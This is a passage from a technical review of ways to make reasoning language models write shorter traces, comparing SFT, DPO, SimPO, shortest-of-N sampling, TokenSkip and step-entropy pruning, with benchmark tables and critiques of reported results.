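SimPO can also require a much larger change than DPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred trace reaches the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 above that of the rejected trace. In the DPO example, a relative shift of 0.02 per token was nearly enough to satisfy the loss.

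SimPO was tested on chat models, with pairs based on the quality of answers rather than their length. After DPO training, the models still gave the preferred answer a lower average probability per token than the rejected one in about half of the training pairs. DPO's loss measures the model's probabilities relative to a reference model's, but the model uses only its own probabilities when it writes, so training can lower the loss without making the model favor the preferred text.

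### SFT barely shortened the traces

Chen and colleagues compared the four ways of training on MATH-500:

| Training | Accuracy | Solutions per trace | Average tokens | Token ratio | Outcome efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 1.00 | 52.3% |
| SFT on the shortest | 93.2% | 3.0 | 2,360 | 0.98 | 60.4% |
| DPO | 94.0% | 2.7 | 1,930 | 0.80 | 65.8% |
| RPO | 91.6% | 2.7 | 2,016 | 0.84 | 64.8% |
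| SimPO | 92.4% | 2.5 | 1,872 | 0.78 | 67.6% |

The SFT examples were 27% shorter than the model's greedy outputs, but training shortened the model's traces by only 2%. One likely reason is that the model had generated the examples itself, so they were similar to what it already tended to produce.

SFT did raise outcome efficiency by 8 points. This measure gives every problem equal weight, while a few very long traces can dominate the average token count. SFT may therefore have removed repetition from many short traces but left the longest ones unchanged, or even lengthened some.

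The preference losses shortened responses by 16% to 22%. They train the model directly against the long trace, whereas SFT doesn't show it what to avoid. RPO's response length falls between those of SFT and DPO, as one might expect from a loss that combines the two.

Chen and colleagues chose SimPO for the rest of their experiments because it saved the most tokens, but these results give no good reason to prefer it to DPO. DPO used only 58 more tokens per problem and solved eight more of the 500 problems. That difference in accuracy could be chance, since a score near 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

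### Cutting out the repeated solutions

The shortest of ten traces can still contain several solutions, and the model trained on these traces with SimPO wrote 2.5 per problem. Chen and colleagues therefore shortened the preferred traces before training. The result is called a pruned trace. They tried three ways of pruning:

- First-correct solution (FCS) keeps the trace up to the end of the first solution with the correct answer.
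- FCS plus reflection also keeps the second solution that reaches the correct answer, so that the example includes one check.
- Greedily diverse solutions keeps adding solutions from the start of the trace as long as they bring in a new strategy.

For each problem, they took the shortest result of each type from the ten samples, so the three versions could come from different traces. Suppose one trace has 900 tokens and reaches its first correct answer after 700, while another has 2,000 tokens and reaches it after 400. The first trace is shorter overall, but FCS would use the second, cut to its first 400 tokens.

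The rejected trace was still the longest sample. These are the results on MATH-500, all with SimPO:

| Preferred trace | Accuracy | Solutions per trace | Average tokens | Token ratio | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest, not pruned | 92.4% | 2.5 | 1,872 | 0.78 | 80.9% |
| FCS | 91.0% | 1.4 | 1,016 | 0.42 | 98.1% |
| FCS plus reflection | 92.8% | 1.9 | 1,331 | 0.55 | 89.5% |
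| Greedily diverse | 91.8% | 1.7 | 1,286 | 0.53 | 93.6% |

Pruning reduced token use far more than the choice of loss did. The trained models used fewer tokens mainly because they wrote fewer solutions. The average length of a solution changed little, from about 750 tokens for the original model to between 700 and 760 for all four trained versions (average tokens divided by average solutions).

FCS saved the most tokens but lowered accuracy by 2 points, or ten problems. Chen and colleagues had worried that it would turn the reasoning model back into an ordinary one that answers once and stops, and they think the harder problems in MATH-500 need more reflection. Including one check in the training examples added 315 tokens per problem and recovered nine of the ten problems. This improvement is 1.8 points in their table but 1.4 in their text.

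The paper also describes the greedily diverse version as significantly less accurate than FCS plus reflection, but the difference is only five problems, too few to rule out chance. The accuracy loss from FCS is more believable because FCS shortens responses the most, but it is still less than two standard errors of a single score.

In the FCS-plus-reflection examples, the check always reaches the correct answer and usually confirms a first solution that was already correct. Traces in which the model makes a mistake and then finds it are longer, so they are less likely to be the shortest of the ten. The training data therefore contains many examples in which the model stops after one check confirms its answer, and few in which a check reveals an error.

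The reported runs with pruned traces all use SimPO, so they don't show how well SFT would have worked on the same traces, or how much of the saving comes from the pruning rather than from the contrast with a very long rejected trace.

### Results on easier and harder problems

Chen and colleagues adopted FCS plus reflection as their main method and tested it on four more benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Token ratio |
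|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 | 0.54 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 2,408 | 1,331 | 0.55 |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 | 0.65 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 | 0.54 |

Chen and colleagues write in the paper's text that the method saved 48.6% of the tokens on MATH-500, but these numbers give 44.7%. The saving on ASDIV is 48.6%, so the figure in the text probably belongs to that benchmark. On their ICML poster, they write only that the method "greatly reduces generated tokens", and the published abstract gives no percentage either.

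On the three easier benchmarks, the model kept its accuracy while using about half the tokens. This is the best evidence in the paper that much of what the model wrote on these problems was unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues say the method also maintains performance on GPQA and AIME, but the evidence there is weaker. The drop on GPQA is one question if they used the 198-question Diamond subset, as seems likely from the scores. On AIME, the model went from 14 correct answers to 13. With a standard error of about 9 percentage points, this result is compatible with no loss or with a loss of ten points.

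After training, the model still wrote more than four times as many tokens on AIME as Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a conventional model, and it solved 13 problems compared with Qwen's 7.

On AIME, the average trace length fell by 46%, but in the traces that contained a correct answer, only about 18% of the tokens came after it. Less repetition after a correct answer therefore can't easily explain the whole reduction. Much of it must have come from shorter first solutions or from less work on the problems the model got wrong, which were more than half of the set. The average number of solutions per trace also fell from 2.6 to 1.7.

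Stopping after a wrong first answer is harmful only if another attempt would have succeeded. The training did little to teach the model to distinguish these problems from ones it would never have solved, because both traces in every pair ended with the correct answer and only the shorter one was rewarded.

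## Choosing the shortest of several correct samples (January to May 2025)

Chen and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem and picked the shortest correct one. The chosen solutions were 27% shorter than the model's usual output. This gap limits how much the model can shorten its output by imitating them, since they don't train it to write anything shorter than they are. The gap grows with the number of samples and with how much the length of the model's solutions varies between attempts at the same problem.

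### How short the shortest of N samples is

Suppose the lengths of a model's correct solutions to a problem roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortest of $N$ such solutions then has an expected length of

$$\mu - \sigma e_N, \qquad e_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The number $e_N$ is how many standard deviations the shortest sample lies below the mean, on average. With a mean of 10,000 tokens, a large and a small spread give very different results:

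| Correct samples | $e_N$ | Shortest, if $\sigma$ = 3,000 | Shortest, if $\sigma$ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8,310 | 9,720 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6,910 | 9,490 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 5,730 | 9,290 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4,700 | 9,120 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2,970 | 8,830 |

Choosing the shortest correct solution from 64 samples saves less for a model whose solution lengths barely vary than choosing from two samples does for a model whose lengths vary a lot. Some models hardly change under this kind of training. Lorup found in *Concise-9B* (2026) that Olmo-3-7B-Think used 97% to 99% as many tokens per trace after training as before.

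The first few samples bring most of the benefit. In *AutoL2S* (2025), using four rejection samples instead of none to choose short training examples roughly doubled the compression of a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that drawing hundreds of samples makes the shortest correct one only marginally shorter.

The $N$ in the formula counts only correct samples. If a model solves a problem one time in four, eight attempts yield two correct solutions on average, and 10% of the time they yield none. If solution lengths have a mean of 10,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 3,000, the shorter of two correct solutions has about 8,300 tokens. When the model always solves the problem, all eight solutions are correct and the shortest has about 5,700. Selection therefore automatically shortens the examples less on hard problems, and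 it leaves many of the hardest problems out of the training data.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured the real spread in four reasoning models. They sampled 20 traces per problem, discarded those that hadn't finished within 32,768 tokens, and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. These are averages over 90 contest problems, from two years of the AIME and one round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

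| Model | Random | Shortest of 20 | Longest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7%, 12,270 tokens | 63.4%, 7,083 tokens | 28.9%, 19,098 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5%, 11,218 tokens | 60.0%, 5,791 tokens | 37.8%, 19,233 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9%, 14,685 tokens | 71.1%, 10,109 tokens | 56.7%, 21,867 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 78.2%, 18,954 tokens | 83.3%, 12,750 tokens | 58.9%, 24,615 tokens |

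Under a normal distribution, the shortest of 20 samples is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. That would make the standard deviation about 2,900 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, or 26% of its mean, and about 2,450 for QwQ-32B, or 17%. But the actual distributions aren't symmetric. QwQ's longest sample is about 7,200 tokens above the average and its shortest only 4,600 below, so with a standard deviation calculated from all the samples, the formula would predict too short a minimum.

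The Distill model has more room for shortening than QwQ or the full R1, which both went through reinforcement learning. Its shortest traces were 48% shorter than a random one, compared with 31% for QwQ and 33% for R1. Nemotron also went through reinforcement learning, but its shortest traces were 42% shorter, so the training method can't be the only cause.

The shortest traces were also right more often than the longest, by 14 to 35 percentage points. Their advantage over a random trace is much less certain, because each shortest-trace score is based on one answer to each of 90 problems, which gives it a standard error of about 5 points.

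This holds only among samples for the same problem. Harder problems still take more reasoning. QwQ averaged 8,400 tokens on the third of the problems it solved most often and 22,300 on the third it solved least often.

### Four ways to shorten Kimi k1.5

In January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 and described four ways to transfer its ability to a model that gives shorter answers. One was shortest-correct fine-tuning. Moonshot had noticed that the model's responses to the same problem varied widely in length, so it sampled eight responses to each problem and fine-tuned on the shortest correct one.

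A second method, model merging, needs no training. Moonshot averaged the weights of a model that reasoned at length and one that answered briefly.

The third method was DPO. The preferred solution was the shortest correct one, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The rejected solutions were either longer wrong ones or correct ones 1.5 times as long as the preferred solution, whereas Chen and colleagues had rejected only correct ones.

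The fourth method added a second phase of reinforcement learning, with a much lower maximum length and a reward for brevity. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and response $i$ gets a value based on where its length falls in the group:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\text{len}_i - \text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max} - \text{len}_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives $\lambda_i$ on top of its reward for correctness, and a wrong one receives $\lambda_i$ only when $\lambda_i$ is negative. For responses of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, $\lambda_i$ is 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens would get 0, so the model gets no bonus for giving up quickly. If all the responses are correct, the shorter ones still get a higher reward.

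Moonshot judged reinforcement learning the most token-efficient of the methods. The model trained this way solved 60.8% of the 2024 AIME problems using 3,272 tokens on average. Its model with the shortest answers scored 88.2% on MATH-500 with about as many tokens as ordinary models use. Moonshot presented the rest of the comparison only as a chart, without exact figures for merging, DPO or shortest-correct fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much less efficient they were.

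The comparison also provides little evidence about shortest-correct fine-tuning in particular, because Moonshot's chart includes it only as a second step after merging. The flagship Kimi k1.5 solved 77.5% of the AIME problems, but the chart's accuracy axis stops well short of that, so the comparison started from a weaker long-reasoning model.

Another Moonshot experiment gives some reason to expect imitation to do worse. The company trained a model for accuracy, once by having it imitate the best of its own samples and once by reinforcement learning that also penalized wrong samples. Imitation needed more samples to reach the same accuracy. Moonshot was trying to improve long reasoning, so the result may not apply to shortening.

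### Drawing out shorter samples with examples

Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested selection by length much more thoroughly, but on non-reasoning models whose solutions were a few hundred tokens long. The five main models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and two specialized in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B. Other researchers later retested the method on R1-Distill models.

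The simplest version sampled 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K or MATH (the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes) and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. This saved only about 12% of the tokens. More samples would have increased the savings slowly, because each doubling of the number of samples reduced the length of the shortest correct solution by roughly the same amount.

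Munkhbat and colleagues therefore tried to make the samples themselves shorter. They prompted the model with eight concise worked examples written by people, GPT-4o or the model itself. With the human-written examples, a single sample was shorter on average than the shortest of 256 ordinary ones. The two methods also combine well, because the model's solutions still vary in length with concise examples in the prompt, so researchers can pick the shortest.

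After fine-tuning, the model no longer needs the examples. These are averages over the five models, and the token ratio averages each model's own ratio over both datasets:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no training | 78.1%, 242 tokens | 46.4%, 480 tokens | 1.00 |
| "Be concise", no training | 78.0%, 215 tokens | 47.8%, 446 tokens | 0.91 |
| Best prompt by Munkhbat and colleagues, no training | 76.7%, 184 tokens | 46.8%, 405 tokens | 0.81 |
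| Trained on the shortest of 16 | 77.1%, 214 tokens | 47.6%, 433 tokens | 0.89 |
| Trained on the shortest of 16, half with examples | 76.2%, 161 tokens | 47.5%, 384 tokens | 0.74 |
| Trained on the shortest of 32, half with examples | 75.9%, 153 tokens | 47.4%, 364 tokens | 0.70 |

The last row is the paper's main result, a saving of 30%. It uses twice as many samples as the simplest version, so it is fairer to compare the two rows with 16 samples. In that comparison, adding concise examples to half of the prompts raised the saving from about 12% to 26%.

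Plain selection shortened solutions only slightly more than a prompt to "be concise", and a better-worded prompt shortened them more than plain selection did. But the prompts worked only on the three general models. Telling DeepSeekMath-7B to be concise reduced its solutions on GSM8K from 182 tokens to 181, while training it on its shortest solutions reduced them to 135 with no loss of accuracy. Training had apparently made the two mathematics models less responsive to instructions about style.

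Munkhbat and colleagues write that the combined method maintains average accuracy. That average combines a gain of 1 point on MATH-500 with a loss of 2.2 points on GSM8K. Gemma-2-2B lost 6.1 points on GSM8K, far more than chance would explain on 1,319 problems.

Sampling accounted for nearly all the computing time. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, 16 ordinary samples per problem took an hour on one H100 processor, and 16 samples with examples took an hour and a half. Fine-tuning took less than two and a half minutes.

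### Keeping hard problems in the training data

When the prompt contains concise examples, a model can fail on problems that need longer solutions, and those problems then drop out of the training data. Munkhbat and colleagues countered this by adding ordinary samples and choosing the shortest correct solution from the combined set. For Llama-3.2-3B trained with the human examples, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 31.8% to 42.0%, compared with 44.4% before training.

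Choosing the shortest solution to each problem matters for the same reason. Choosing the shortest solutions from the whole collection instead favors easy problems. Models trained on those solutions used 64% of their original tokens, rather than 71%, but kept only 96% of their original accuracy, rather than 99%. Gemma-2-2B kept only 76%, rather than 91%.

The trained models used 20% to 40% fewer tokens on the two easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, and the reduction shrank as the problems got harder. Munkhbat and colleagues conclude that the original models had been writing too much on easy problems. Part of the pattern probably also arises because harder problems have fewer correct samples to choose from. The breakdown by difficulty includes only token counts, so it would not show a loss of accuracy on the hardest level.

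The source of the solutions also affected accuracy. Fine-tuning on the datasets' human-written solutions lowered accuracy by about 12 points on both benchmarks. On MATH-500, fine-tuning on GPT-4o's concise solutions lowered it by 6 points, while fine-tuning on the models' own short solutions did not lower it.

The combined method's training examples were about half as long as the models' ordinary solutions, and the trained models' outputs were 70% as long. Part of this gap comes from wrong answers, which tend to be longer and never appear among the examples. The outputs still picked up much more of the examples' brevity than in Chen and colleagues' SFT run, which barely shortened the outputs.

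The kind of text to remove may explain this. One GSM8K problem is to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white fiber. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B wrote what it needed to calculate, then worked through three numbered steps that restated the question. After training, it wrote two short calculations and the answer. A model can drop such phrases anywhere in a solution, but a reasoning model that repeats whole solutions has to learn when to stop, and a short example shows this only once, at its end.

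### The same problems with short, long or random traces

If a model writes less after training on short examples, the cause could be the length of the examples or just the extra training. Hassid and colleagues separated the two in May 2025. They took the 1,000 problems of S1, a dataset for teaching ordinary models to reason at length, and had QwQ-32B write ten traces for each. From these they built three training sets, with the shortest, the longest or a random trace for every problem. They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on each set and tested every resulting model 20 times per problem:

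| Model and training traces | GPQA Diamond | Three mathematics contests |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, shortest | 64.8%, 10,845 tokens | 57.9%, 16,706 tokens |
| 32B, random | 62.5%, 11,566 tokens | 56.3%, 17,729 tokens |
| 32B, longest | 63.7%, 12,279 tokens | 56.0%, 18,094 tokens |
| 7B, shortest | 40.3%, 13,093 tokens | 18.0%, 23,256 tokens |
| 7B, random | 39.1%, 14,095 tokens | 18.2%, 24,686 tokens |
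| 7B, longest | 38.5%, 15,528 tokens | 16.8%, 25,586 tokens |

This experiment tests selection by length but not self-training, because the Qwen-2.5 models were trained on traces from QwQ. They had not been trained to reason at length before, so they had no existing overthinking to reduce.

Both models wrote the least after training on the shortest traces and the most after training on the longest, on both GPQA and the contests. *ChainPrune* reports the same order for short, medium and long training samples.

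Hassid and colleagues also conclude that training on short traces makes models more accurate, but their evidence is thin. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.6 points higher on the contests when trained on short traces rather than random ones. Nearly all of that gain came from the 30 HMMT problems, where its score rose from 40.8% to 45.2%. On the 2024 AIME it lost half a point. The smaller model gained nothing on the contests.

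Any real gain might come more from the short traces being correct than from their being short. Hassid and colleagues chose the traces by length and do not describe checking the answers. On contest problems, QwQ's shortest traces were right 71% of the time, compared with 57% for its longest, so the set of short traces probably contained fewer mistakes.

The savings over random traces were also small, at 6% to 7%. If QwQ's lengths varied as much on the S1 problems as on the contest problems, the shortest of ten traces would have been about a quarter shorter than a random one, and most of that difference would not have carried over to the models trained on the shortest traces.

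## Training on traces with tokens or steps removed (2025)

Researchers can delete part of a correct trace and fine-tune the model on the rest, which allows training examples shorter than anything the model wrote, unlike picking the shortest of several samples. Chen and colleagues kept only the part of a trace up to the first correct solution. Two methods from 2025 delete text from the middle of the trace. TokenSkip removes single tokens, and step-entropy pruning removes whole steps. Both papers reported large reductions in tokens. When another group tried the methods on two R1-Distill models, accuracy fell sharply, and in three of the four cases the model wrote more than before.

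### TokenSkip

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, started from the idea that words like "so" and "since" contribute less to an answer than numbers and equations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a trace for each training problem, and the researchers discard traces with wrong answers.
2. A small second model, LLMLingua-2, scores each token. It learned from labels by GPT-4, and the score is its estimate of the probability that the token is important.
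3. The researchers pick a ratio between 0.5 and 1.0 at random for each trace and keep that share of the tokens, choosing those with the highest scores and leaving them in their original order.
4. They fine-tune the model on the problem, the ratio, the remaining tokens and the answer, in that order.

After training, a user can put a ratio in the prompt to choose how much the model writes. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes only about two hours on two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

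Xia and colleagues tested only ordinary models with traces of a few hundred tokens. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Setting | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2%, 213 tokens | 48.6%, 503 tokens |
| Prompt asking for 50% fewer words | 83.7%, 189 tokens | 47.8%, 471 tokens |
| TokenSkip, ratio 0.9 | 86.1%, 198 tokens | 47.8%, 448 tokens |
| TokenSkip, ratio 0.7 | 82.5%, 150 tokens | 46.7%, 349 tokens |
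| TokenSkip, ratio 0.5 | 78.2%, 113 tokens | 40.2%, 292 tokens |

The model followed the requested ratio far better than it followed the prompt. Larger models lost less accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 181 tokens instead of 313 and lost less than 0.4 points.

The reduction in tokens on MATH-500 comes partly from the generation limit. Many outputs reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, so Xia and colleagues multiplied the limit by the ratio, which lowered it to 512 tokens at a ratio of 0.5. With the full limit, accuracy at ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 was 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than the original model's, but the token counts in the table come from the runs with the lower limit.

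Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reran TokenSkip without such a limit, as a baseline for their own method in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, and found smaller savings. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, averaged over ratios from 0.5 to 0.9, TokenSkip saved 13.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.3% of its original value, compared with 28% and 7.8% in Xia and colleagues' results. Across four pairs of model and benchmark, the rerun saved 10% to 20% of the tokens, with a relative accuracy loss of 2% to 4%. So TokenSkip shortens short traces, but by less than the ratio in the prompt suggests.

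### Replacing low-entropy steps with a marker

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, removed whole steps, which they defined as the pieces of a trace between blank lines. They chose the steps by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log_2 p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave each possible token $w$ at that point. If only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08 bits. A step's entropy is the sum of its tokens' entropies. Li and colleagues reason that a step the model could predict with near certainty adds little information, so the answer shouldn't depend on it much.

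One method ranks the steps of each trace by entropy, replaces the lowest 80% with a special skip marker, and fine-tunes the model on the shortened traces. The fine-tuned model then writes skip markers itself.

Take a shop that has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 9 pens. The table shows what the two methods might leave of a three-line solution, with scores invented for the illustration:

| Full trace | TokenSkip, ratio about 0.6 | Step entropy |
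|---|---|---|
| There are 3 boxes with 12 pens each. | 3 boxes 12 pens | (skip marker) |
| So the shop has 3 × 12 = 36 pens. | 3 × 12 = 36 pens | (skip marker) |
| It sells 9, so 36 − 9 = 27 are left. | sells 9 36 − 9 = 27 | It sells 9, so 36 − 9 = 27 are left. |

TokenSkip keeps the whole calculation but breaks the grammar. Real examples can be worse, because LLMLingua-2 wasn't trained on mathematics. In one from Xia and colleagues, the equation 26 − 5 = 21 loses its equals sign. Step-entropy pruning leaves a grammatical sentence that doesn't show how 36 was calculated. The multiplication was easy to predict once the model had written the line before it, but a model trained on the pruned version has to produce 36 without writing either line.

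Li and colleagues first tested the pruned traces without any training, by putting each one into the prompt and having the model write only the final answer. On 50 problems, accuracy held until they had replaced more than 80% of the steps, whereas replacing random steps lowered accuracy from 40% onward. This comparison gives their method an advantage, because the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens, while a random 80% would contain about 80%. Short steps tend to have low entropy because a step's entropy is summed over its tokens.

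*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the choices at an equal number of tokens. It selects sentences instead of steps and uses each sentence's average entropy instead of its total. Keeping the high-entropy sentences, as Li and colleagues' method aims to do, did slightly worse than keeping random ones for all six models, on both the 2025 AIME and a set of logic puzzles. Entropy therefore seems to be a poor way to choose which parts of a trace to remove. This test also involved no training, so it doesn't show how a model fine-tuned on such traces would perform.

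For training, Li and colleagues pruned traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept about 70,000 that had at most 4,096 tokens. They followed SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and skipped steps:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5%, 298 tokens | 88.2%, 3,704 tokens | 63.3%, 15,843 tokens |
| SFT | 78.5%, 170 tokens | 85.9%, 2,776 tokens | 56.7%, 9,231 tokens |
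| SFT and reinforcement learning | 79.2%, 168 tokens | 85.0%, 2,439 tokens | 57.1%, 6,839 tokens |

SFT alone had a token ratio of 0.57 to 0.75 on these tests, well below the 0.98 that Chen and colleagues got from SFT on whole samples. The second stage was sensitive to the choice of rewards. When Li and colleagues rewarded only correctness and skipping, without penalties for too many markers or too much text, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51% and the model used 10% more tokens than before training.

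### The retest on R1-Distill models

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, are a different team from the one that reran TokenSkip on short traces. In February 2026 they compared both pruning methods with their own, which trains on fresh short samples at every step. These are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500, two years of the AIME and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest:

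| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 59.0% | 10,178 | 1.00 |
| TokenSkip | 28.7% | 19,378 | 1.90 |
| Step entropy | 40.8% | 8,819 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.3% | 8,199 | 1.00 |
| TokenSkip | 55.6% | 12,838 | 1.57 |
| Step entropy | 46.0% | 9,348 | 1.14 |

Many of the TokenSkip traces in the retest probably ran to the 32,768-token generation limit without finishing. *DRP* (2025) reports that R1-Distill models sometimes repeat the same text until they reach the limit, which can raise average token use up to fivefold. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 2,533 tokens to 12,715, as it would if a third of the traces ran to the limit and the rest stayed as long as before. Accuracy fell by 32 points, which is also about a third of the problems. For the larger model, the same calculation gives 8% of traces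 at the limit, and accuracy fell by 6 points.

On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter step-entropy model used only 29% as many tokens as the original model, and its accuracy fell by 5 points. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 10.0% while it used 14% more tokens. Pruned reasoning seems to have been enough for short problems but not for long ones.

### Is broken text to blame?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models need to train on coherent, well-formed sentences. This is plausible because SFT changes a model most where it gives the next token a low probability, and that probability can be very low where an edit joins two pieces of text the model would never have written together. When the trained model writes on its own, it has to continue thousands of tokens of text unlike most of what it has seen. Xia and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could turn a pruned trace back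 into full sentences, but reading a short broken text is easier than reasoning at length in such text.

As evidence, Zhao and colleagues point to Munkhbat and colleagues' method, which trains on whole short samples. In the same test, it lost 1.7 points on the larger model and 3.4 on the smaller one. But it hardly changed the length of the larger model's output (a token ratio of 0.99), so it had little chance to do harm there. The retest doesn't include a proper comparison, which would train one model on fluent and broken versions of the same reasoning, at equal length.

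An earlier experiment supports part of the explanation and complicates the rest. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on long traces by DeepSeek-R1, after deleting tokens either with TokenSkip or with a method of their own. Their method keeps the tokens that become much easier to predict once the scoring model knows the question and the answer. They had also trained the scoring model on mathematical reasoning, because an ordinary one had deleted variables and the 3 in the fraction 1/3. The results on MATH-500 were:

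| Tokens kept, approximately | TokenSkip | Yuan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.2%, 5,012 tokens | 90.2%, 5,012 tokens |
| 90% | 86.6%, 4,941 tokens | 91.6%, 4,703 tokens |
| 70% | 78.2%, 6,566 tokens | 86.4%, 3,310 tokens |
| 50% | 47.8%, 9,824 tokens | 75.6%, 2,036 tokens |

With TokenSkip, the more text the researchers deleted, the more the trained model wrote, so TokenSkip lengthens long traces outside the retest too. But their own method deleted nearly as many tokens and the traces got shorter, so the effect on length depends on which tokens are deleted, not just how many. In one of their examples, the ordinary scoring model damaged even the marker that opens the reasoning. If TokenSkip did the same to closing markers, the model would have had few examples of how to stop. Fluency may also matter, since the text left by the better scoring model reads more like normal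 prose.

The step-entropy results also count against a simple version of the explanation, because they show that well-formed sentences aren't enough if the steps that led to them are removed. This method leaves every step it keeps intact, yet accuracy on the larger model fell further than with TokenSkip.

### How far to trust the retest

Zhao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues were each promoting their own method, so they had little reason to get the best results from TokenSkip. However, Wenjie Li of Hong Kong Polytechnic University is an author of both TokenSkip and the retest, which makes a careless implementation less likely. The retest team also tried nine ratios and reported the one with the best trade-off, 0.7.

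Some settings differed. LLMLingua-2 accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers cut the long traces into chunks and scored each without the others. TokenSkip's accuracy equals its pass@N on every benchmark, which should happen only if the model answered each problem once or gave the same answer every time. The researchers may have used greedy decoding for this method alone, and greedy decoding makes loops more likely.

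Li and colleagues also ran TokenSkip. In their comparison it used 11% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 28% fewer on the 2024 AIME, but accuracy fell by 5.2 and 12.3 points. All three teams that have tried TokenSkip on long traces found substantial losses of accuracy, but the other two found that the traces got longer.

The conflict over step entropy is harder to explain. After SFT alone, Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the one in the retest solved 10.0%, a gap of 14 problems out of 30. Because both scores come from SFT alone, leaving out reinforcement learning can't explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues describe their setup for TokenSkip but not for step entropy. The two papers also report different GSM8K results for the untrained model, 78.5% with 298 tokens in one and 92.5% with 1,701 in the other. The original result is best treated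 as unconfirmed until someone repeats the training.

### Removing whole parts of a trace

Other methods choose what to cut by its role in the solution. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey, notes that methods working on steps or larger segments put more weight on coherence than those working on tokens. *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) fine-tunes R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on traces cut in three ways. Cutting the verification gave the best balance of accuracy and token count, while cutting heavily from the whole trace lowered accuracy. This fits the example of the pens, where the calculation is still complete without the check, but the next line doesn't follow if the multiplication is missing.

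*ChainPrune* merges steps that mean the same thing across several sampled traces, then picks short paths through the merged steps. It reports 28.1% fewer tokens over five benchmarks with no drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy on MATH-500 with pruned traces that kept one check.

These results are much better than those of either method in the retest. However, both *ChainPrune* and Chen and colleagues trained on preference pairs. Even without pruning, this training had shortened Chen and colleagues' traces more than SFT had, so the advantage could come from the pruning, the preference loss or both. Later, researchers who wanted short examples without gaps had the model rewrite its own trace.

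## Preference pairs of short and long solutions (2025)

The choice of solutions in a preference pair affects what the model learns. Chen and colleagues always preferred the shortest correct solution to the longest correct one. In 2025, other groups included wrong solutions in their pairs or ignored correctness when choosing them. Most of these groups used SimPO, the loss that Chen and colleagues had settled on.

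### Four ways to pair the same solutions

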